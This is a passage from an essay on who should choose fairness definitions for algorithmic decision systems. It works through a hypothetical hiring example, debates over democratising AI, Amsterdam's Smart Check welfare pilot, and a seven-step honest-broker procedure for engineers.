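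Suppose the employer wants to keep the single cutoff and tries to meet the four conditions. The publicity condition requires it to publish the rule and its reasons. Wong credits Northpointe with doing this for COMPAS after ProPublica's criticism, but also wants organisations to explain in plain language who gains and who loses. The employer would therefore have to publish both that 80% of its hires in each group do well and that capable applicants' chances of a job differ between the groups.

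Much like Rawls's public reason, the relevance condition limits which reasons the employer can give. Fair-minded people would have to accept them as relevant if they were looking for terms they could justify to one another. Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never explain who counts as fair-minded.

Wong therefore considers a stricter version from the philosopher Gabriele Badano. Under this version, decision-makers must look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and they may not override vulnerable people's claims for overall efficiency. The employer would struggle to defend the single cutoff by pointing to its 560 good hires.

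Badano's test still does not settle the choice, because the result depends on whether it compares groups or individuals. If it compares capable applicants by group, the worse-off group has a 50% chance of a job under the single cutoff, 56% under demographic parity and 58% under equal opportunity, so equal opportunity is slightly better. If it compares individuals, the worst-off are group A's Low scorers, who have no chance under any of the three rules, although 100 of them are capable. The best option for them is a lottery among all 2,000 applicants, which gives everyone a 35% chance but produces only 287 good hires.

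The revision and appeal condition requires that people can challenge a decision and that decision-makers reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear. A rejected applicant could ask the employer to review their application again, and could also challenge the rule itself. If an investigation found that managers underrate group B's Low scorers, and that capable applicants from group B really have a 33% chance of a job, the employer would have to reconsider its choice.

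The last condition is enforcement. Wong wants public agencies to make private organisations meet the other three conditions, because a company that adopted them voluntarily could drop them when they became inconvenient. In the United States, the EEOC would be an obvious choice, but it has just voted to stop collecting the yearly workforce reports that would help it do this.

An employer could satisfy all four conditions without giving applicants a vote. Daniels and Sabin recommend including a broad range of stakeholders, but only to test whether the reasons for a decision are relevant. Under their framework, decision-makers answer to the people affected but still make the decision themselves. This is an advantage in hiring, because nobody knows who the 2,000 applicants are until they apply, and by then the engineers have built the model. But applicants whose arguments are rejected still have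 to trust that the employer considered them.

Wong also worries that debate based on formal reasoning could exclude people who don't argue in that style, and suggests making room for personal stories and rhetoric.

### Himmelreich's objections and the replies

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, and gives five objections.

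One objection to calls for participation is that they have weak grounds. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI* that Himmelreich considers three possible justifications: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. For example, a court is coercive with or without a risk score, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around the system.

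Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because banks, hospitals and courts all use it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. This sense seems too broad to help, since nobody can opt out of electricity either, and that does not entitle every customer to help design power stations. Their reply about pervasive effects is stronger. They argue that designers build values into a system, including a view of what is fair, so its effects do not come only from the surrounding society. In the hiring example, switching from the single cutoff to equal opportunity moves about 135 jobs from group A to group B, while the employer, the applicants and the labour market stay the same.

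Himmelreich also objects that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions, since democracies already have legislatures, regulators and courts. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) answer in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law that requires watermarks on AI-generated text does not settle whether companies may replace their translators with AI. They also cite research showing that Dutch civil servants often develop algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians.

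This reply rebuts the claim that existing institutions are already sufficient. But it may support Himmelreich's proposal to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of involving more people directly. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) likewise favours indirect democratic oversight, partly because direct participation would put a heavy burden on citizens.

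Himmelreich's third objection is that this burden can itself cause injustice. The most marginalised people tend to have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so the better-off may end up with more influence. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this danger and add that an agency might use poor people's knowledge to make its system run more smoothly while giving them little in return. They suggest paying participants, recording their views so that others can check whether those views had any effect, and involving them more in governing systems than in designing them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should compare the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system, and notes that they already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure.

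Himmelreich's fourth objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks some problems and its attention creates others. Applicants who debated the employer's cutoff might forget people who never applied because the advertisement put them off. But engineers and managers overlook things too. Lin's *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024) draws on research suggesting that groups whose members think differently can identify a wider range of risks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who takes part and how much they learn about the system first.

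The final objection is that participation is the wrong response to injustice. People call for it after an algorithm discriminates, but a majority can discriminate too. Lin points out that Himmelreich's argument mainly targets democracy understood as competitive elections or as adding up preferences. The argument is persuasive against a simple vote, because a group that makes up 5% of applicants could lose every time even if each of its members had an equal vote.

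Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough and want guaranteed representation for the affected groups. They think this would help prevent discrimination, but concede that there may be better ways to prevent it. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI, but accepts that it may have real drawbacks.

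### Equal relations

Wielinga and Buijsman can make that concession because their main argument does not depend on better results. They hold that a procedure should treat people as equals, which requires giving them a voice and taking what they say seriously. They cite decades of research, much of it on courts, in which people were more satisfied with a decision when the process seemed fair, even if they lost.

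Wielinga and Buijsman also describe an experiment in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had groups divide goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. Letting the groups discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. This may mean that people value having a voice or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, that participants tried other divisions and found none better.

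Evidence about satisfaction cannot show what people are owed, so the argument also needs a moral premise. Wielinga and Buijsman take it from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable say in return. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well today but can stop tomorrow. On this view, applicants have a complaint even if the employer happens to choose the fairest rule, because they still depend on the employer's goodwill.

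The complaint is weaker against one firm among many than against a government. But if most firms bought the same model from one supplier, an applicant scored Low at one firm would be scored Low at most others, and the supplier's choices would look much more like a government's.

### Consultation as cover

An organisation can also make a decision first and then consult people to make it look legitimate, which critics call "participation-washing". In *Power to the People* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues also worry that participation can be used to co-opt people, and add that it is easily confused with mere inclusion or consultation. Lin calls it "democracy washing" when companies describe so many activities as democratising AI that nobody looks closely at any of them.

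Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may think a result is fairer after discussing it, even when nothing changes. A company could therefore hold a discussion just to quiet its critics.

A common way to distinguish real influence from the appearance of it is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate or educate people into supporting a plan. Consultation is higher, but officials can still ignore what they hear. On the top rungs, citizens share the power to decide or hold it themselves. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that only the top rungs protect people from domination, and that real control would have to include the option of refusing a system altogether, which organisers often exclude.

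Their proposals for giving participation "teeth" are more modest. The law would require an independent person or body, trained in working with stakeholders, to help design a system. This person or body would advise on whom to include and check whether the developers considered participants' views. Developers would have to publish what participants said and how they responded, and participants could contest what was published. The EU's AI Act falls well short of this, since it refers to involving stakeholders "when relevant" and states that organisations "could" do so.

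In the hiring example, such a body could stop the employer from meeting with group B and then ignoring what the group said, but it could not require the employer to adopt equal opportunity. Even with this power, participation would stay below the top of Arnstein's ladder.

### A food charity builds a rule by voting

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues went further and let stakeholders shape the rule itself. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation. Choosing a nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve people in greater need.

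Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. An algorithm used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then choose whether those rules or the algorithm's estimate represented them better.

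For each new donation, all the models rank the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only three models:

| Possible recipient | Staff model | Volunteer model | Recipient model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
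| Shelter | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Food pantry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Church kitchen | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The food pantry wins because no model ranks it last, although only one ranks it first. Staff see the highest-ranked organisations and make the final choice.

Participants generally felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. By the researchers' measures, the combined system also distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Building the models taught participants about algorithms and revealed inconsistencies in how the charity had made decisions.

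Even here, somebody had to decide how much each group's vote counted. If the staff model in the table counted three times as much as each of the others, the shelter would beat the pantry by 7 points to 6. WeBuildAI asked the participants themselves to set the weights. That is reasonable, but somebody still had to choose the participants.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to this kind of scheme in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), because democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. Wong makes the same objection to an earlier proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues to let people vote on which facts an algorithm may use. Counting votes does not require anyone to give reasons, answer other people's reasons or learn from those whom the system harms.

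The charity was also an unusually easy case, because everyone involved wanted food to reach hungry people and the system did not accuse anyone of anything. Applicants competing for the same 700 jobs have much less in common.

### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Amsterdam consulted people who had far more to lose. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can request bank records and visit applicants at home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reports a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors.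 It predicted that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

Amsterdam took more care than most governments. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam used a model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them.

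Officials also chose a definition of fairness, which was that people from different groups should face wrongful investigation at similar rates. This is close to equal opportunity, if not being investigated counts as the favourable outcome.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council did not. This was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade it. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three concerns:

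- Some of the variables, such as year of birth, would make the algorithm discriminatory.
- Using so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded to the first concern by removing age and other variables, but they did not stop. Only that concern was about how the model treated different groups, so a better fairness definition would not have answered the other two.

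In May 2022 the developers tested their first model. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. They also tested the city's caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data so that past applications with serious errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost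 all sensitive characteristics.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the rates for migrants overall would not guarantee fair treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Multicalibration addresses a related problem, but only for groups that someone has thought to list.

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. A human also reviewed each one. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

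The city described the results more favorably, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists examined several versions of the model along with data from the pilot, so their findings about its performance deserve more weight. The change of direction is harder to interpret. The model learned only from people the city had previously investigated, who may have differed from the new applicants. Some of the change may also have been due to chance, because even 1,600 applications include few wrongly flagged people in each group.

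In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the algorithm did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. That fairly describes the changes to the model, but the decision to stop followed from the pilot's results and came 20 months after the Participation Council had asked for it. The elected council also had little influence. Elisabeth IJmker, one of its members, said that the council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that officials were informing members, not asking them to vote. By 2024 the city had discontinued the Participation Council.

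The episode doesn't prove that the Participation Council was right about everything. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members feared another scandal. They had reason to be afraid after a national algorithm helped authorities wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

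When the city stopped Smart Check, it also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was a decision too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

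### Can the public speak for benefit recipients?

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes research suggesting that a city would be misled if it tried to avoid the conflict by consulting the general public instead. In three surveys, more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chose whether benefit claims should be handled by human staff, who would take longer (for example, eight weeks), or by a faster AI system with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

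Many people accepted slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others to choose the AI. The researchers also asked each group to guess how the other would answer. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, and paying British participants for accurate guesses did not correct this. Recipients guessed the other group's answers more accurately.

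General opinion surveys would hide this difference, because most respondents do not receive benefits. A citizens' jury, in which randomly chosen people learn about an issue and discuss it before making recommendations, might hide it too. Lin considers such juries promising, and in 2019 two British juries discussed how to trade accuracy against explainability in AI. But only about 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents receive welfare, so a random jury of 25 would include about one recipient. That person would have to explain the system's effects to 24 others who would probably misjudge those effects. A city could solve this by reserving more places for recipients, but it would then have to decide how many.

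The surveys asked about hypothetical choices that did not involve fairness definitions, so they don't show which definition recipients would prefer. They are still relevant to Wong's proposal, because telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator increased their trust only slightly. Wong could reply that a right of appeal exists to correct mistakes, whether or not it increases trust. But a government is unlikely to gain much trust from benefit recipients by offering an appeals process.

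### What participation can provide

Information is the easiest thing for affected people to contribute. For example, the Participation Council's objection to year of birth led the developers to remove age from the model. In the hiring example, workers from group B might know that managers rarely give them the projects that lead to good appraisals. If they told the engineers, the engineers would know where to look for label bias. People can provide this information without having a vote, but it helps only if someone acts on it.

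Consent is much harder to obtain. Someone who needs welfare to pay the rent cannot freely refuse the conditions attached to it. A job applicant who reads the employer's rule and applies anyway comes closer to consenting, at least if other employers use different rules. But the employer can't agree on a separate rule with each applicant, because all 2,000 are competing for the same 700 jobs.

A veto would work better for deciding whether to build a system than for choosing a definition of fairness. If capable applicants from each group could veto any rule that gave them a worse chance than some alternative, group B would block the single cutoff and group A would block equal opportunity and demographic parity, leaving the employer with no rule. A veto over Smart Check would at least have produced a clear answer in March 2022 and saved the cost of the pilot. But it would have left the caseworkers'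 bias in place, and other residents also have an interest in how the city checks claims.

Participation adds legitimacy only within limits. Fifteen advisers can't bind a whole city, and Birhane, Isaac and colleagues accept that democratic institutions should settle some norms, especially where the state enforces the law by coercion. The urban right to AI would give residents power over a system's objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leave the technical settings to experts. For Smart Check, the city could have combined participation with democratic authority by requiring a public vote of the elected council whenever the Participation Council objected. Benefit recipients could then have forced politicians to respond to their reasons for objecting before the city spent another year on the model, while the elected council would still have made the final decision.

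A private employer has no elected council to turn to. It could pay a panel of past applicants from both groups to question its reasons for the rule, and let the panel publish its objections. The next 2,000 applicants would not have authorized the panel to speak for them, so the employer would still have to defend the rule to each of them.

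## Can engineers set out the options and leave the choice to others?

An employer who has to defend a hiring rule to applicants needs to know how the results would have differed under other rules. Engineers can work this out, so they may have a role between choosing a fairness definition themselves and waiting for instructions.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described a role for scientists in which they set out the options and leave the choice to others. A review in American Scientist repeats his comparison between the roles scientists can play and the ways a local might answer a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" would describe a healthy diet. A "science arbiter" would answer whatever questions the visitor thought to ask. An "issue advocate" would steer the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" would describe all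 the restaurants. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a definition of the honest broker as someone who tries to expand or at least clarify the range of choices, so that the decision-maker can narrow it according to their own values.

In the hiring example, an advocate would argue for equal opportunity. A broker would give the employer the figures for all three rules and add options the employer hadn't thought of, such as a training course for Low scorers.

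Advocacy is legitimate if it is open. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke uses the term "stealth issue advocate" for experts who hide their advocacy behind science. An engineer who chooses predictive parity and then reports that "the model passed its fairness test" is doing this, perhaps without realising it. A colleague who chose demographic parity could report that the same model failed, and both reports would be true.

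Pielke thinks a debate sometimes doesn't need brokers, because its advocates together cover all the options. The COMPAS dispute eventually came close to this. Inside a company, though, often nobody speaks for group B's rejected applicants, so the employer hears only about the options its engineers mention.

### Why a standard test is not enough

Because definitions of fairness conflict, systems cannot all meet a single minimum standard that would spare engineers from writing a menu of options. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict*, Raghavan therefore suggests using metrics as diagnostics, which can reveal a serious problem but cannot certify that a system is fair.

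Someone still has to interpret the alert. Raghavan mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A difference suggests that the decision-maker weighs errors differently for different groups. Under the single cutoff, the employer hires 100 incapable applicants from group A and rejects 100 capable ones, a ratio of 1. In group B the figures are 40 and 160, a ratio of 0.25. The ratios differ because group B has more Low scorers, not because the employer is more afraid of bad hires from that group. The difference gives the employer a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of a double standard.

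A diagnostic can also miss a problem. Researchers have designed models that hand some cases to a human, and Raghavan explains that such a model can meet all the conflicting definitions on the cases it keeps. Suppose the hiring model decides on everyone in group A, but in group B only on the 200 High scorers and 200 of the Low scorers, chosen at random. Half of those 400 people are capable, as in group A. Of the applicants it decides on, the model selects 50% of each group and 80% of the capable people in each, and 80% of its hires do well, so it passes every group test. The other 600 applicants from group B, 120 of them capable, go to a recruiter, and the original conflict remains in the hiring process as a whole.

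### A procedure for advisers

An engineer who wants to act as a broker could work through seven steps:

1. List the value choices in the design, including those that come before training, such as the target variable and which groups to check.
2. Find out who has authority over each choice. The law has settled some of them, the employer can settle others, and for some there may be no obvious owner.
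3. Calculate what several defensible rules would do to each group. A rule is defensible if someone could support it with a reason that goes beyond their own advantage. The list should include the rule that each side of the dispute prefers.
4. Test how far the results depend on disputed facts.
5. Describe the options in language the decision-maker understands, and check that they have understood.
6. Record the decision, the reasons for it and any dissent.
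7. Give applicants a way to appeal, and agree when to review the rule and what evidence would change it.

The steps will not always run in this order. Fish and Stark discuss an objection by JafariNaimi and colleagues to design methods that first identify values and then apply them. JafariNaimi and colleagues would treat a value as a hypothesis to try out on a situation. An employer might endorse equal opportunity in principle and then have doubts on learning that it means turning away 135 High scorers. The engineers would then have to go back to the first step.

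### Conflicting priorities at Kiva

Even people who share a mission may disagree about what belongs on the list. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues held three workshops with nine employees from five departments at Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums, most often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommendations affect which loans people see, and so which borrowers get money. The employees chose the factors that should shape search results and emails, and discussed how each would affect borrowers and lenders.

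The employees disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One compared loans to stalls at a farmers' market, where sellers take turns in the best places. Another worried about "playing God" and suggested giving lenders good filters so they could decide for themselves who was most deserving. Personalised recommendations that show lenders loans like those they have already funded may keep them lending, which helps borrowers as a whole, but they favour some borrowers over others.

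The employees in each workshop agreed on three indicators to watch. The most popular were lender conversion (roughly, how many people become regular lenders) and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or almost fully funded. The employees found it much harder to combine the indicators into an overall judgement of fairness, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the rest. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore recommend using the indicators to start discussions, without expecting complete agreement.

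Lender conversion is an odd measure of fairness, since any commercial website would track something like it. The employees reasoned that more lenders mean more funded loans, but a borrower whose loan rarely appears in the search results might not be satisfied with that. No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops, and the researchers cite privacy, language and logistics as obstacles. The workshops are therefore good evidence that staff can state their own disagreements openly, but weak evidence of what borrowers would put on the list.

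### Testing the disputed facts

In the hiring example, the main disputed fact is u, the share of group B's Low scorers who would do the job well. Based on the appraisals, u is 20%, but managers may underrate group B.

The single cutoff still produces the most good hires if u is really 40%. Demographic parity would produce as many only if u reached 80%, the figure for High scorers, so the employer can rely on the single cutoff producing more unless the appraisals are badly wrong.

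The comparison between the two fairness rules is much more fragile. Under demographic parity, 56% of group A's capable applicants get a job. The share in group B is

(160 + 150u)/(160 + 800u)

The two shares are equal when u is about 24%, and at that point demographic parity and equal opportunity are the same rule. Equal opportunity produces more good hires when u is lower, and demographic parity produces more when u is higher. An error of four percentage points in the appraisals would reverse the ranking, and the employer would have to hire and fairly appraise about 400 of these Low scorers to estimate u that precisely. The engineers should tell the employer that the difference of nine good hires between the two rules is too uncertain to influence the choice.

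### Do people understand the options?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether members of the American public understood fairness definitions presented as hiring rules. In the first study, 147 people read about demographic parity and answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. They averaged 6.2 correct answers.

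The second study gave 349 people one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of equal opportunity. One version compared unqualified applicants who received offers, and the other compared qualified applicants who did not. The average score was 53%, but most of the questions had only two answers, so guessing would have scored nearly 50%. The researchers also dropped different questions for different rules because some worked badly, which makes comparisons between the rules less exact.

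People did worst on the version about qualified applicants who received no offer, and several could not see why an employer would reject them. An engineer can state the same condition as "the share of capable applicants who get a job". This may be easier to follow, although Saha and colleagues did not test it.

People with a degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. In the second study, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. An engineer will therefore learn little from an employer saying that the rule is clear. Asking the employer to explain the rule in their own words is a better check, since people who could do this correctly averaged 83%.

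People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. The researchers worry that people who don't understand a rule may be the least likely to protest it. But the correlation was only 0.11, so this is more a reason for concern than an established pattern.

Someone who understands a definition of fairness may still misunderstand the system. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, suggest that people judge fairness by their own, often incomplete, picture of how a system works. This could explain why people reject systems that meet a formal definition, but they have not yet collected data to test the idea.

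### A sample record

Suppose groups A and B differ in race, the employer is American, and the engineers have the second model described earlier, which matches the first model's 560 good hires with a smaller gap in selection rates. It selects about 437 people from group A and 263 from group B, and 80% of its hires in each group do well. The engineers could put the options on one page:

| Option | Hired (A, B) | Good hires | Hired out of every 100 capable applicants (A, B) | The same, if managers underrate group B | Legal position |
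| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. First model, one cutoff | 500, 200 | 560 | 80, 50 | 80, 33 | Employer may have to justify the gap |
| 2. Second model, one cutoff | 437, 263 | 560 | 70, 66 | Not yet known | As for option 1, but someone may challenge the motive |
| 3. Equal opportunity | 365, 335 | 479 | 58, 58 | 58, 45 | Race-based cutoffs banned since 1991 |
| 4. Demographic parity | 350, 350 | 470 | 56, 59 | 56, 46 | Race-based cutoffs banned since 1991 |

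The rest of the page would record what happened next:

| Entry | Record |
| --- | --- |
| Who decides | The head of hiring, with advice from the engineers, the company's lawyers and a panel of past applicants |
| Choices made before training | "Good" means a good appraisal after one year. The head of hiring approved this. Nobody has checked the appraisals for bias. |
| Decision | Option 2, for this year only |
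| Reasons | It finds as many good hires as option 1 and misses 50 fewer capable applicants from group B. It misses 50 more from group A, which we accept because their chances remain slightly higher. |
| Dissent | One lawyer preferred option 1, because a court might treat option 2 as racial balancing. One engineer wanted to check the appraisals first. |
| Appeals | Rejected applicants can ask a recruiter to correct errors in their application. They can also object to the rule, and the panel will publish the objections. |
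| Review | In twelve months, or sooner if people who appraise work without knowing who did it rate group B higher than managers do |

Some companies will not want to write this page, since an applicant who sues might obtain it. But without it, next year's engineers would not know that the choice of model was deliberate or that nobody had checked the appraisals.

There is a little evidence on whether tools for keeping such records are useful. For *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lazo (2020) built a spreadsheet that guides designers from general ideas of fairness to specific requirements and prompts them to justify each decision. Twelve students, staff and graduates used it to design an imaginary system for loan decisions, then audited a design Lazo had prepared.

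Eleven of the twelve found the tool useful. In about half an hour, they wrote an average of almost four requirements and recorded about 17 design decisions. They were less positive about how well it helped them choose between designs. When they audited the prepared design, eleven agreed that the designer had stated their assumptions about fairness, but only a slight majority understood the reasons for those assumptions. Seven said they would consider the system's decision fair even if it went against them.

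The trial shows that people can use such a tool and mostly like it, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the tool leads to fairer designs or even to better records. Even if the twelve had been a random sample, seven out of twelve would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 28% to 85%. Lazo also left out the stage of resolving conflicts, the hardest part of the hiring example, because it requires real stakeholders.

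### Whoever writes the menu

Without the second model, the employer would have seen a serious conflict between good hires and equal chances, and only the first option would have been legal. Engineers who stop after training one model have therefore already made much of the choice, however neutrally they present the results.

The wording of the options can also affect the choice. An engineer could truthfully say that, compared with the single cutoff, equal opportunity "costs 81 good hires" or that it "gives jobs to 27 more capable people from group B". An employer who hears only the first statement may choose differently from one who hears only the second.

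No engineer can list every option, so people can only approximate the honest broker's role. A mixed team is likely to come closer than one person. According to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, a society for the social study of science, honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals. The employer could let its lawyers and the panel of past applicants add options, and ask the engineers to list any options they rejected. An engineer with a strong view could then add a signed recommendation below the table, so the employer can recognise it as advocacy.

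### When disclosure does not help

Publishing the page would not be enough to make the choice accountable, because a full account of every value choice would be too long for most people to read. Kiva's employees had this problem with lenders, so they had to shorten the page about each borrower and put the details behind a link, which many lenders apparently never open.

Engineers may also be unable to explain everything they know. An experienced engineer may distrust a set of appraisals without being able to say what looks wrong about them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has warned that if experts must justify themselves in terms that outsiders understand, they may replace their real reasons with ones that are easier to explain.

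Disclosing engineers' motives can also fail to reveal a system's effects. A widely used American system for selecting patients for extra care predicted the cost of their care as a proxy for their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of black patients, because less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The designers could have honestly explained why they chose to predict cost without anyone noticing this problem, which researchers found by measuring the system's effects on patients. But people find only the effects they think to measure, as Amsterdam's developers learned when journalists checked how their welfare model treated applicants with children.

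Fish and Stark think that everyone affected by a model should be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it about the values involved and the real world. The comprehension scores suggest that many applicants could not do this from a table alone. They would need someone to interpret the table, such as a trade union, a regulator or an adviser chosen by the panel of past applicants and paid by the employer.

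### If the client will not choose

The employer may look at the four options and tell the engineers to do whatever they think best. That could be a genuine delegation, and if so, the engineers should ask for it in writing and record their reasons. Perhaps more often, the employer doesn't want to be associated with a controversial decision. Raghavan doubts that companies have either the expertise or the incentive to analyse social inequalities as deeply as some reformers would like.

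While applications are waiting, the engineers could propose a provisional default. It should be lawful, easy to reverse and as uncontroversial as possible. For example, the employer could first hire the applicants whom both models score High, since they would be hired under either option 1 or option 2, and hold back the remaining jobs until somebody chooses an option. The engineers should tell the employer in writing how the default affects each group and when it expires. Provisional rules tend to become permanent, so the engineers could also set the system to stop making recommendations on that date unless someone with authority renews the default.

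If the date passes without a decision, the engineers can take the page to someone with authority over the client, such as a senior executive, the legal department or the board. This works best when the page contains a specific question, which is harder to ignore than a general concern about bias. An example is "Do you accept that capable applicants from group B have a 50% chance of a job and those from group A have 80%?" It can still fail. When the engineer warned about the insurance software, the client said she didn't care.

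As a last resort, an engineer can withdraw. An engineer who would have accepted any of the lawful options doesn't object to the system's purpose, and would be leaving because nobody will take responsibility for the rule. That reason is stronger for a welfare system than for one employer's hiring model, and stronger still if the client wants the engineers to tell applicants that the system "passed its fairness test".
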